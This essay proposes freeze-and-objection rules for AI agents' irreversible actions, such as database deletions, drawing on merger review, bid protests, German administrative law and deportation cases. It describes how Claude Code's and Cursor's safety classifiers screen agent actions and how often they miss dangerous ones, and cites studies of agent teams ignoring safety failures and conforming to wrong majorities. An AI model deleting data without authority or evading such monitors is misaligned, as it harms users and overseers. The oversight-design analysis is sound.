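Companies reported 202 deals to the American agencies in October 2026 and 260 in November, according to preliminary figures in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026). That is seven to nine a day for two agencies with full-time staff. A company whose agents make 100,000 tool calls a day would face about 800 irreversible ones if Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent applied to it. If it announced them all, a notice would arrive every 36 seconds of an eight-hour day, and people would soon stop reading. If the size threshold excluded 99 in 100, somebody could properly read the eight notices left each day.

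Even a well-staffed office can waste the waiting period. Baer reports that the two American agencies used to spend more than 17 of the first 30 days deciding which of them would investigate a deal. They cut this to about 10 days, and the FTC's competition bureau then issued 40 per cent fewer second requests, which Baer attributes to the extra time for a first look. If a notice about the customer records sits in a general IT inbox for three of its four hours, billing has only one hour to react.

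Waits also add up for agents, whereas a merger has only one closing. A job with five irreversible steps and a four-hour wait before each would take 20 working hours longer. The agent could announce all five steps together at the start if it knows them in advance, but an unplanned step like the PocketOS deletion would need its own wait.

Some software already holds irreversible actions in a public queue. Compound, a blockchain lending service, makes approved changes to its program wait two days in public before they take effect. In September 2021 a buggy change passed through the whole process, including the wait, because nobody watching the queue understood the change well enough to catch the bug. The program began paying out tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens by mistake. The process had no exemption for urgent repairs, so the faulty program kept running for about a week while the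 fix went through the same steps.

For customer emails, a queue can help even if nobody reads the notices. Suppose an agent has written 500 renewal emails with the wrong price. If the harness releases 20 an hour instead of all 500 at once, the first complaint may come in time to keep most of them from going out, provided that whoever answers it can stop the queue.

The company would have no such second chance after deleting the customer records, so it matters more who is notified beforehand. The harness could notify every team whose software has read the database in the past year and start the waiting period only when each team has opened the notice, much as the American waiting period starts only when the filing is complete. A colleague on holiday would then delay the deletion without knowing it. The company should probably accept that delay or find her deputy if the loss would exceed $118,000,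 but it could start the waiting period without her for smaller losses.

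## Who may object and what an objection must say

A notice about the customer records may reach dozens of people if it goes to every team whose software has read the database. Most of them know little about billing, and any of them can be mistaken. The company has to decide whose objection stops the deletion and how much that person must write.

### What each objector knows and wants

| Objector | What they can usually see | What they gain from delay |
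|---|---|---|
| The user who gave the agent its task | The purpose of the task, and often the agent's progress | Usually nothing, since their own work has to wait |
| The operator, meaning the company or department that runs the agent | Logs and rules covering all its agents | Little, though people may blame it more for an accident than for a late job |
| An affected outsider, such as billing or a customer | How they use the thing at stake, but often not the pending action | Sometimes a lot, and they rarely pay for the delay |
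| Another agent | Shared files, messages and whatever its tools can reach | Nothing of its own, but the action may conflict with its task |
| An automated check | Only the inputs its designers chose | Nothing |

The user and the operator hardly need a freeze, because the user can cancel the task and the operator can switch the agent off without convincing a reviewer. A freeze matters to people who don't control the agent, but those who know most about the consequences may also profit from delay. A supplier whose contract an agent is about to cancel may be the first to notice that the agent has picked the wrong contract, but she also earns money for every day the cancellation is delayed. Excluding everyone with an interest would exclude some of the best witnesses, so it makes more sense to let her object and have the reviewer take her interest into account.

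Giving every member of a very large group the power to object is harder. If each of the 40,000 customers could suspend the deletion, and each wrongly objected to only one deletion in 10,000, about 98 per cent of sound deletions would stop. Billing, or an employee responsible for customers' data, could object on their behalf.

### One objection or two

The earlier example treated colleagues as a single group that objects to 5 per cent of sound deletions. That share depends on how many people get the notice. Suppose 50 people get the notice, and each wrongly objects to 1 per cent of sound deletions. If their mistakes are unrelated and one objection is enough to freeze a deletion, the share of sound deletions that freeze is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Requiring two objections cuts the share to about 9 per cent.

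But two objections are also harder to get when the deletion is wrong. Suppose three of the 50 know the database well enough to spot a real error, and each does so 60 per cent of the time. They catch about 94 per cent of wrong deletions if one objection is enough, and 65 per cent if two of them have to object. (Lucky objections from the other 47 would narrow the gap somewhat.)

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a design for authorising agents' changes to computer systems, offers a compromise in which some evaluators can reject a change alone, while rejections from the others count only once they reach a threshold. The company could likewise let any one of the three knowledgeable people freeze the deletion, but require objections from two people among everybody else.

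The next table applies these rules to 10,000 deletions without a backup. As before, 100 of them are wrong, a wrong deletion costs $200,000, a needless one-day freeze costs $500, and the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| What triggers a freeze | Sound deletions frozen | Wrong deletions caught | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection from anyone | 39% | 94% | $3.2 million |
| Two objections from anyone | 9% | 65% | $7.5 million |
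| One from the three who know the database, or two from the others | 11% | 94% | $1.8 million |

Holding every deletion for a day would cost about $5 million, and suspending a deletion only after two objections from anyone would cost more. The two-objection rule makes sense only when a wrong deletion would cost between about $6,800 and $52,500. Below that range the company should ignore objections, and above it the company should act on the first one. None of the three rules is worthwhile if there is a good backup.

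The mixed rule works best, but the company has to know who the three people are. Access logs can show whose software reads the database, though they would miss the colleague in the original example, who works on another team. Her message alone wouldn't stop the deletion under the mixed rule. The harness could forward her message to billing, who could object themselves if the waiting period is long enough.

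### Committees and vetoes in economics

Economists have studied the same tradeoff in firms that choose projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares ways of organising decision-makers who all make errors of judgment. Suppose two evaluators each independently approve a certain project with probability p. If either can approve it alone, it goes ahead with probability p(2 − p). If both must approve, the probability is p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is never negative, so requiring both approvals stops more bad projects but also more good ones.

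Sah and Stiglitz also say in the 1985 working-paper version that, apart from the costs of coordination, letting any one unit veto a project is equivalent to requiring every unit's approval. If any one of 50 people can freeze an action by objecting, the action is therefore about as hard to get through as if all 50 had to vote for it. But someone who never opens the notice blocks the action only if everyone's approval is required.

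Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied committees of n people in which a project needs k approvals, so n − k + 1 objections stop it. They found that the best k rises as the committee grows, but by less than one for each added member. The number of objections needed to stop a project should therefore rise too. A rule that lets one objection trigger a suspension may suit a committee of three but not a committee of 50.

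The best k also depends on the ratio

β = (1 − α)z₂ / (αz₁)

where α is the share of good projects, z₁ the gain from a good one and z₂ the loss from a bad one. For deletions, z₁ can stand for the $500 saved by avoiding a needless delay. Then β is about 4 without a backup and 0.04 with one. Majority rule is best when β is 1 and members are equally likely to make either kind of error. When β is above 1 and members are more likely to pass a bad project than to reject a good one, a minority should be able to stop it. The deletion without a backup fits that description.

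Sah and Stiglitz assume all members are equally able. When three people know the database and 47 don't, the company can do better than any rule that counts all votes equally.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem among people who all mean well. Each of them can take some initiative alone, and each estimates its value with a random error. The most optimistic person decides the outcome, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody who is far too optimistic. If the initiative's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, the chance that somebody undertakes it is about 50 per cent with only four people. One example is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 although many others could have done so and hadn't.

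The paper applies the same reasoning to vetoes. Cases in which any one person can spoil an initiative are "formally equivalent to the original unilateralist curse, with merely the sign reversed". The most pessimistic person then decides, so four people with vetoes would block a comparably beneficial initiative about half the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes there reflect national interests, but others may reflect different estimates of the common good.

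A freeze does less damage than a veto because a mistaken objection only delays the action instead of preventing it. The unilateralist's curse is also a reason not to let agents act alone. If several agents can each delete a database, the one that most underestimates the database's value is the most likely to delete it, and nobody can reverse its mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the group share its information, hold a majority vote, or defer to an existing institution. Someone who can't consult the others could instead imagine that she is the most pessimistic person in the group and ask whether she would still want to stop the action. This is good advice if her colleagues have looked at the same deletion with information as good as hers, but bad advice if she alone knows about next week's invoice run or nobody else has read the notice. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring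 to one's peers might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. If a reviewer can correct her, the colleague has less reason to suppress her doubts.

### Objectors who make the same mistake

The figures for 50 people assume unrelated errors, which is especially doubtful when the objectors are AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

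effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) ≈ 2.2 for n = 9

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports greater overlap in errors among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

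None of these studies tested objections to tool calls, but they suggest that a company shouldn't count two similar models as two objectors. If both wrongly flag a database as still in use, requiring two objections won't prevent an unwarranted suspension. As with two approvers, the second objector should work from a different source, such as the access logs.

### A bare no, a reason or evidence

A company could let a simple "no" suspend a deletion, or it could require the objector to give a reason or evidence, such as an access log. A simple "no" is fastest, but the reviewer then has to guess what the objector is worried about.

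The voting rules of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports volunteer free software projects, require anyone who vetoes a code change to give a technical justification, for example that the change opens a security hole. A veto without one "is invalid and has no weight". A valid veto takes only one negative vote from a qualified voter, generally a member of the project's management committee. Nobody can overrule it, and it stands until the voter withdraws it. Someone who dislikes a change but can't say why can vote −0.5, which records the doubt without blocking the change.

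Somebody still has to judge whether a reason is good enough. An older set of rules, Apache's *PMC Voting Procedures*, lets the chair declare a veto invalid if the reason given for it is invalid. That gives the chair some of the reviewer's power before any review begins. For a freeze, it would be safer for the harness to check only that a reason exists and names a particular pending action, and to let the reviewer judge whether the reason is good enough.

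Apache allows vetoes of code changes but not of releases, even though releases are usually harder to reverse because the public can download and keep copies. A freeze that covers only irreversible actions would do the opposite. Apache's ban on release vetoes makes sense when a veto can last forever, since one stubborn volunteer could otherwise keep a project from ever publishing anything. It is less useful as a guide for a freeze that ends when a reviewer decides.

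How much a requirement helps depends on whom it discourages. Suppose that having to write a reason prevents half of the mistaken objections, because people check before they write, and none of the correct ones. With 50 people and a one-objection rule, the share of sound deletions frozen would fall from 39 to 22 per cent, and the three people who know the database would still catch 94 per cent of the wrong deletions. Now suppose the company requires evidence, and this prevents nine in ten mistaken objections but also half of the correct ones, since knowledgeable people may lack access to the logs. Only 5 per cent of sound deletions would be frozen, but the three would catch just 66 per cent of the wrong ones. These proportions are invented, but for a deletion that could cost $200,000, losing correct objections is much worse than reviewing some mistaken ones.

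*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) shows what evidence can add at the review stage. It tested ways for several parties to vote on changes to a shared model. Majority voting let through a change that harmed one party, and unanimity let a party that was wrong block a correct fix. The conflicts disappeared when a veto stood only if an independent test house had measured the disputed cases again. However, success was guaranteed because the experiment gave the test house the true answers, which real reviewers have to find themselves.

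For the customer records, a person should only have to write a sentence such as "billing may still use this database, ask the invoicing team", which takes ten seconds and shows the reviewer where to look. Requiring a reason filters out few objections from AI agents, because a language model can produce a plausible one for almost anything. An agent should have to point to a fact that the harness can check, such as a log entry.

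### The automated objector in Claude Code

The check in Claude Code's auto mode is an objector that examines actions one by one, and it was far better than the human testers at blocking dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works. The harness lets low-risk calls skip the check, including file searches and edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually reverse. Most other calls, such as shell commands and requests to outside services, go to a classifier, a model used only to allow or block them.

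In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs. If it does, the classifier gets the same material again in a second stage and is instructed to reason carefully before deciding. The harness blocks the call only if the classifier flags it again.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
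| Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 invented cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage works like an objector and the second like a reviewer, with a freeze of a few seconds in between. A block stands only if both agree, so the second stage has much the same effect as requiring two objections. It prevents about 810 wrongful blocks per 10,000 harmless calls but lets more dangerous actions through. The size of that increase is uncertain because it amounts to only about five actions among 52 real cases.

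The second stage is probably worth having for most commands. But if 1 per cent of actions are dangerous, it does more harm than good when missing a dangerous action is over 77 times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe one. For the deletion without a backup, the ratio is 400. A harness could therefore keep the second stage for ordinary commands and send unrecoverable deletions flagged by the first stage directly to a person.

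The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent could claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the classifier might wrongly allow it. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because attackers can hide instructions in a web page or file. In its tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

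This means the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that don't depend on the agent's account. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, it now receives the current state of the project's files. Anthropic reported in August that, after this and other changes, the classifier's miss rate on attacks invented by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12 to 7 per cent. A check on database deletions could receive the access logs in the same way.

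A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the block. The harness prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, so a single block doesn't trigger human review. If no user is present when the harness reaches either limit, it ends the session.

Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS was using, now has a similar check. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier can open project files, including a script that the agent wants to run, before deciding. This gives it more information than Anthropic's classifier has, but may also expose it to hostile text in those files. It blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and returns an explanation to the agent. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of chats. Cursor's developers also ran the same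 case repeatedly. If the classifier allowed it six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear.

### Do agents object to one another?

Billing could have its own agent read every notice in full, at any hour. But experiments from 2026 suggest that agents in groups often fail to act on problems they could have caught.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No program could meet both of the task's targets, which were to catch 95 per cent of cases and to keep costs below $1,000 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases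 caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models and 5 or less with the remaining two.

Much of the gap came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer had one part to write, and the teams less often tested the whole program on real data. When they found that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as another agent's job. Accounting for testing, discovery and attempted repairs reduced the average gap across all five models from 24 points to 4. In a second task, building a news recommender, these behaviours explained less of the gap.

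Srinivasan and colleagues tested ways to make AI agents attend to safety while writing software. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having agents review each other's work or requiring them to report concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Naming a lead without written requirements worked for some models but not others. The researchers tested only Claude models, and the agents were not objecting to one another's actions.

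A second approver can make the first careless. If objections work the same way, sending the notice to more recipients could result in fewer errors being caught. If the three people who know the database rely on one another and each catches only 25 per cent of errors, together they catch 58 per cent, slightly less than one of them would catch alone when feeling responsible. The company should probably name one person or agent to examine each serious deletion, while still letting everyone else object.

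Agents may also drop a correct view when others disagree. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents factual questions, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, then showed them three other agents giving the same wrong answer. Depending on the model, 8 to 90 per cent of the agents that had been right switched to the wrong answer. In three of the four models, the internal activity of agents that switched still showed traces of the original reasoning, such as the unstated step "Spain". These were fairly small models, and such traces don't prove that an agent still "believes" its first answer. But the group's agreement clearly overstated the support for the wrong answer.

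In Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, a simple model shows when a correct minority can still win the others over. Let c be the share of disagreements in which an agent repeats the majority's answer instead of its own. Let a be the share of those cases in which it also adopts that answer in private, and let γ be the net rate at which open disagreement leads agents to the right answer. A small correct minority grows only if

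c < γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, for example, agents have to state their own view in more than 60 per cent of disagreements. Experiments with nine models broadly fitted this pattern, and discussion helped more when the agents were told to answer honestly. Models that reason before answering voiced more dissent, but they also privately adopted the majority's answer more often, so their teams still tended to settle on wrong answers.

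An automatic freeze helps an agent that disagrees with its group, because it has to convince only a reviewer outside the group. But the agent still has to object before the others change its answer. The harness should therefore ask each agent for objections separately, before showing it the others' answers, and keep its first answer on record. In Ni and Zou's experiment, one model switched to the majority's answer on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its earlier answer, and on 89 per cent when that answer was hidden.

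## Automatic suspension or a decision first: appeals, contract protests and injunctions

An objection from the right person, with a good reason and solid evidence, can still fail if it doesn't automatically suspend the action. In January 2007, police in French Guiana, a French territory in South America, stopped Luan de Souza Ribeiro and his mother at a road check. He was an 18-year-old Brazilian who had lived there with his parents since he was seven, but he had no residence papers, and the authorities ordered his removal that morning. At 3.11 the next afternoon he faxed two requests to the administrative court in Cayenne, one to annul the order and an urgent one to suspend it in the meantime. The authorities deported him to Brazil at 4 pm.

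The judge then declared the urgent request pointless, because de Souza Ribeiro had already gone. Almost nine months later the same court annulled the removal order, because his school certificates showed that he had lived in France since the age of 13, and French law protected such residents from removal.

The European Court of Human Rights describes these events in *Case of De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), along with the rules that would have protected him in mainland France. There, a person had 48 hours to appeal against a removal order, and the authorities couldn't deport them during that time. An appeal extended the bar until a French court decided, which it had to do within 72 hours. This combined a standstill period with an automatic freeze, lasting up to about five days in all. De Souza Ribeiro sent his faxes about 29 hours after the order, so he would have met the deadline.

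In French Guiana he could only ask a judge to suspend the removal, which the judge could do if the matter was urgent and there were serious doubts about whether the removal was lawful. He probably met both conditions, since the evidence he sent that afternoon was enough to win the case later. But the police did not have to wait for the judge to read it before removing him.

### When Europe requires automatic suspension

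The European Court of Human Rights requires automatic suspension when someone claims that deportation would expose them to a real risk of torture, ill-treatment or death. It requires this because the harm would be irreversible. The same rule protects people who challenge a collective expulsion, in which a state removes a group without examining each person's case. The Court doesn't require automatic suspension for claims about family life, but the state must still give the person a real chance to have an independent body examine the claim thoroughly.

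France failed even the looser test, because no court could have examined the case in 49 minutes. The judges ruled unanimously against France and awarded de Souza Ribeiro €3,000 for his distress.

The French government argued that automatic suspension might overload the courts in French Guiana, given the number of removal orders there. Three organisations that support migrants told the Court that in 2010 the authorities held 6,073 people in a centre with 38 places and expelled 4,057 of them, after an average of 1.4 days. They said that only 717 of those held saw the judge responsible for detention. The Court replied that states have a duty to organise their courts so that the courts can cope with the caseload.

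That reply is easier for a human rights court to give than for a company to follow. If 555 objections arrive and the reviewer can handle 200, the other 355 actions stay suspended for longer, and the company bears the consequences. It has to deal with the backlog itself, either by hiring reviewers or by narrowing the class of actions that an objection suspends.

The government also argued that the deportation had done nothing irreversible. De Souza Ribeiro was single and healthy and had grandparents in Brazil, and he was back within seven months, although illegally. A smaller panel of the Court had accepted much of this in 2011, by four votes to three. In their joint dissent, Spielmann, Berro-Lefevre and Power (2011) objected that the majority had judged reversibility by what did happen after the deportation, whereas in torture cases the Court considers what might happen to the person. The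 dissenters saw no logical reason for the difference, because a sudden separation from one's family can be devastating too.

They were right about the timing, whatever one thinks of family-life claims in general. As with the PocketOS deletion, a lucky recovery can't inform the decision whether to wait, because it comes afterwards.

Judge Zdravka Kalaydjieva agreed with the 2012 judgment but doubted that it would prevent a repeat. Nobody had examined de Souza Ribeiro's case before the plane left, so she saw no reason to think that the authorities would have looked more carefully if he had feared torture. She thought the only solution was a law that bars deportation until a court has had a reasonable chance to decide whether to suspend it.

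She proposes a short automatic hold, followed by a decision on whether to continue it. Any rule that suspends an action for some objections but not others needs such a hold, because somebody has to read the objection to find out which kind it is.

### The German rule and its exceptions

Germany has much more detailed rules for automatically suspending decisions by public authorities, such as an order to demolish a building. Section 80 of its *Code of Administrative Court Procedure*, in Neil Mussett's English translation, begins with the rule that "an objection and a rescissory action shall have suspensive effect". A rescissory action is a lawsuit to annul the decision. The person affected normally has a month to object, and the Code doesn't require reasons at that stage.

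The list of exceptions has grown over time. The current German text, *VwGO* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2026), contains five. The right-hand column gives a likely justification for each, since the Code doesn't state one.

| No automatic suspension for | Likely justification |
|---|---|
| Taxes, fees and other public charges | The state can refund the money if the objector wins |
| Police orders that can't wait | The harm would happen during the delay |
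| Cases named in other statutes, especially other people's objections to investments or new jobs | Delay is expensive for whoever is building |
| Other people's objections to federal transport routes and mobile phone networks | The public needs the project soon |
| Decisions that the authority orders to take effect immediately | Something about this case makes waiting too harmful |

The exceptions for taxes and police orders fit the earlier calculation. H is low for taxes because a wrong bill does limited harm, and D is high for police orders because delay can lead to deaths. A harness could have similar exceptions for payments between a company's own accounts and for urgent security patches.

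The exceptions for investments and transport routes are harder to justify in this way, because a motorway is not much easier to undo than a demolition. They apply to third parties, such as neighbours who object to somebody else's permit. The colleague who worries about billing is also a third party. A company that copied these exceptions would take the automatic freeze away from the people who need it most, because they can't stop the agent themselves, as the user and the operator can.

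The last exception lets the authority that made the decision order immediate execution while an objection is pending, if this is in the public interest or in the overriding interest of someone involved. The authority must explain in writing why this decision can't wait. It may skip the explanation only for an emergency measure that it labels as such, for example when lives or property are in danger.

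An authority that wants its decision carried out is a poor judge of whether the matter is urgent. The objector can therefore ask a court to restore the suspension, even before suing. The court can restore all or part of it, set a time limit, or require the objector to provide security (money or a guarantee to cover losses). In urgent cases the presiding judge can decide alone. If the authority has already carried out its decision, the court can order it to reverse what it did.

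Courts can sometimes reverse an action after it has been carried out. In January 2026 Munich ended a 30 km/h speed limit on Landshuter Allee and took down the signs. According to the Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Bavaria's higher administrative court, a lower court suspended the change on 13 February because it was probably unlawful, and made the city put the signs back. A court can't restore deleted records that have no backup, so a freeze helps only if it starts before the deletion.

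Under the Code, a court comparing the consequences of going ahead with a large infrastructure project and of waiting should now normally suspend only the measures that would otherwise cause irreversible harm. It could, for instance, forbid a railway company to fell an old wood but let it continue surveying the route. The same approach would suit the storage agent, which could go on compressing files and listing old databases while the harness holds back only the contested deletion.

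German courts also issue *Hängebeschlüsse*, or "hanging orders", which briefly keep things as they are while the court decides whether to grant a suspension, much as Kalaydjieva recommended for deportations. The federal government's bill, the *Entwurf eines Siebten Gesetzes zur Änderung der Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung und anderer Gesetze* (2026), would write this practice into the Code. It would also let a court attach conditions when it refuses a suspension, such as requiring a builder who continues with a project to provide security for the damage.

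### The stay on American government contracts

When an American government agency awards a contract, a losing bidder can file an objection, called a bid protest, with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. The protest can automatically stop the winner from starting work. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 created this stay, and the Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests* (2016) explains the procedure.

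To get the stay, the bidder must generally protest within ten days of the award, or within five days of a debriefing, at which the agency explains why the bidder lost. GAO notifies the agency within one working day, after which the agency may not let work begin. If work has already begun, the agency must order the winner to stop. The agency has 30 days to send GAO its account and documents, and the protester then has ten days to reply. GAO must decide within 100 days of the protest.

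The protester has to set out detailed legal and factual grounds, but the stay doesn't depend on anyone finding them convincing. GAO can dismiss a frivolous protest at any time, which ends the stay early. After an award, only a bidder with a direct economic interest can protest, which excludes concerned citizens and most subcontractors.

GAO can only recommend a remedy, because an office of Congress can't give orders to the executive branch. But agencies declined to follow its recommendations in full in only seven cases between fiscal years 2001 and 2011. The 100-day wait would achieve little if agencies routinely ignored the result, and so would a review whose findings the data team can disregard.

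An agency can override the stay if it states in writing that "urgent and compelling circumstances" don't permit waiting. After an award, it can also rely on the best interests of the United States. Courts have accepted overrides for guard dogs at military bases in Afghanistan, where a gap in the service could have led to security breaches, and for cockpit video recorders on aircraft due to deploy to Bosnia. GAO can't review an override, so a protester has to sue in the Court of Federal Claims to challenge it.

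One such lawsuit led to a 2026 ruling on what the protester has to prove. In October 2023 the government chose a new company to run a warehouse for its emergency stock of medicines. Life Science Logistics, which had won the previous ten-year contract in 2011, protested on 20 November. The agency overrode the stay on 7 December. Life Science Logistics sued on 13 December, and the court ruled against the override on 21 December. GAO upheld the protest on 27 February 2024, one day before its deadline. If the override had stood, the new company could have run the warehouse for more than two months under an award that GAO found faulty.

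The government appealed, arguing that Life Science Logistics should have had to meet the test for an injunction, which includes showing that it would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected this in *Life Science Logistics, LLC v. United States* (2026). Congress had put no such burden on protesters, and a protester who challenges an override needs to show only that it was arbitrary. The judges also worried that if protesters had to prove their whole case to undo a baseless override, agencies would have reason to override most stays, if not all of them.

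A company that lets the data team override a freeze faces the same risk. Suppose the team calls the deletion urgent, claiming that the storage contract renews at midnight. The colleague should be able to challenge the override by pointing out that the contract renews next month. If she also had to prove that billing uses the records, the team could defeat any freeze by calling its deletion urgent.

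Bidders can instead take the same protest directly to the Court of Federal Claims, where there is no automatic stay and they have to persuade a judge to order a halt. The Congressional Research Service considers the automatic stay one reason for GAO's popularity with bidders. Critics suspect that some bidders protest only to delay a rival, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Objecting to the use of personal data

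European data protection law lets an objector freeze the use of her own data only. Under Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a person can object, on grounds relating to her own situation, when an organisation uses her data for a public task or for its own "legitimate interests". Article 18(1)(d) then entitles her to have the organisation restrict its use of the data while it checks whether its reasons outweigh hers.

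During the restriction, the organisation may store the data but may otherwise use it only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights, or for an important public interest. It must tell her before it lifts the restriction. To resume using the data, it must show compelling grounds, so she doesn't have to prove that the use is wrong. The weakness is that the organisation judges its own case unless she complains to a regulator or a court.

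Letting all 40,000 customers object would be practical if each could delay the deletion of only their own record. If one in 10,000 objected by mistake, the company would keep four records for a while and delete the other 39,996 on time.

Article 18 wouldn't cover every such customer. The right to object under Article 21 doesn't apply to data a company uses because a contract requires it, as is probably the case for most billing records. But Article 18(1)(c) covers data that the company no longer needs and the customer needs for a legal claim, so a customer disputing an invoice could insist that the company keep her record. Billing gains little from a freeze on single records, because it needs all of them to send invoices.

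### Injunctions and emergency orders

A person who asks an American federal court for a preliminary injunction has to justify the freeze before it begins. The leading case is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it can injure whales. The Supreme Court held that the applicant must show four things:

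- she is likely to win the case;
- she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships favours her;
- the injunction is in the public interest.

The Supreme Court considered the lower courts too lenient for accepting a possibility of irreparable harm. The groups lost mainly because the Court gave more weight to the Navy's need for realistic training than to the harm they described.

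The first requirement separates this test from Posner's formula, under which a large enough harm can make up for a weak case. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about how much of that flexibility remains after *Winter*. Under a strict reading, a court would refuse a freeze to someone with a 40 per cent chance of being right, even if a wrong action would do 400 times as much harm as a day's delay.

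A judge usually needs days or weeks to decide on a preliminary injunction. When that is too slow, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary before hearing the other side. To get an order without that hearing, the applicant must give specific facts, under oath, showing that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could respond. Such an order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer period.

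A restraining order serves much the same purpose as a German hanging order. Both depend on a judge reading the request in time, and the judge in de Souza Ribeiro's case had the power to act but didn't get the chance.

### Late requests to stop an execution

Although an execution is irreversible, American courts are reluctant to stay one when the prisoner asks at the last moment. States generally wait for the first appeal before carrying out a death sentence. Late requests tend to come after years of litigation and raise a new point, such as the method of execution.

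In *Nelson v. Campbell* (2004), the Supreme Court described a strong presumption against staying an execution if the prisoner could have brought the claim early enough for a court to decide it without a stay. In *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), it wrote that last-minute stays should be "the extreme exception, not the norm". The concern is that prisoners could otherwise postpone an execution indefinitely by raising one claim after another.

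*Dunn v. Ray* (2019) shows how this can go wrong. Domineque Ray, a Muslim prisoner in Alabama, wanted his imam beside him in the execution chamber, where the prison allowed only its own Christian chaplain. An appeals court stayed the execution to consider his claim. The Supreme Court lifted the stay by five votes to four, and Alabama executed him that evening. The majority's reason was that Ray had sued only ten days before an execution date he had known about for almost three months. Justice Elena Kagan answered in her dissent that he had sued five days after the warden refused his request.

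The majority measured Ray's delay from the day he learned his execution date, while Kagan measured it from the day he learned he had something to object to. Kagan's method is better for agents. A colleague who objects one minute before the deletion isn't late if she opened the notice only a minute earlier. But if she has had the notice for a week and the reviewer has already rejected her first objection, it's reasonable to require her to persuade the reviewer before a second objection pauses the agent again.

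### Speed, mistakes and the burden of proof

| Rule | What starts the freeze | Who has to justify what | When it normally ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from mainland France, 2007 | The removal order, then the appeal | The court reviews whether the removal is lawful | With the court's decision, due within 72 hours |
| German administrative decisions | An objection or lawsuit | The authority must explain any immediate execution | When the dispute is over, or some months after the objector loses in the first court |
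| American contract protests | GAO's notice to the agency | The agency must explain any override | With GAO's decision, within 100 days |
| EU objections to data use | The person's objection and request | The organisation must show compelling grounds | When the organisation has checked |
| Temporary restraining order | A judge's order | The objector must show immediate, irreparable harm | After at most 14 days, unless extended |
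| Preliminary injunction | A judge's order | The objector must meet the four-part test | Usually with the judgment |

An automatic freeze is faster because it begins without a decision. The Court of Federal Claims ruled quickly on the medicine warehouse, in eight days, but it had that long only because a warehouse contract moves slowly. The agent at PocketOS would have finished long before any ruling.

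The two approaches also lead to different mistakes. Automatic suspension stops many proper actions, including most of those objected to in the customer records example. Requiring a decision before suspension avoids many of these unnecessary stops but lets wrong actions through when the objector can't prove her point in time. The reviewer also has to make that decision at the stage when the least evidence is available. De Souza Ribeiro's case was simple and well documented, but it still took a court hearing to establish that the removal was unlawful.

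The burden of proof matters most when one side holds the evidence. In a contract protest, the agency has the scoring sheets, which the losing bidder may never have seen, and must give GAO the relevant documents within 30 days. In the storage example, the data team controls the access logs, and an automatic freeze gives it a reason to produce them.

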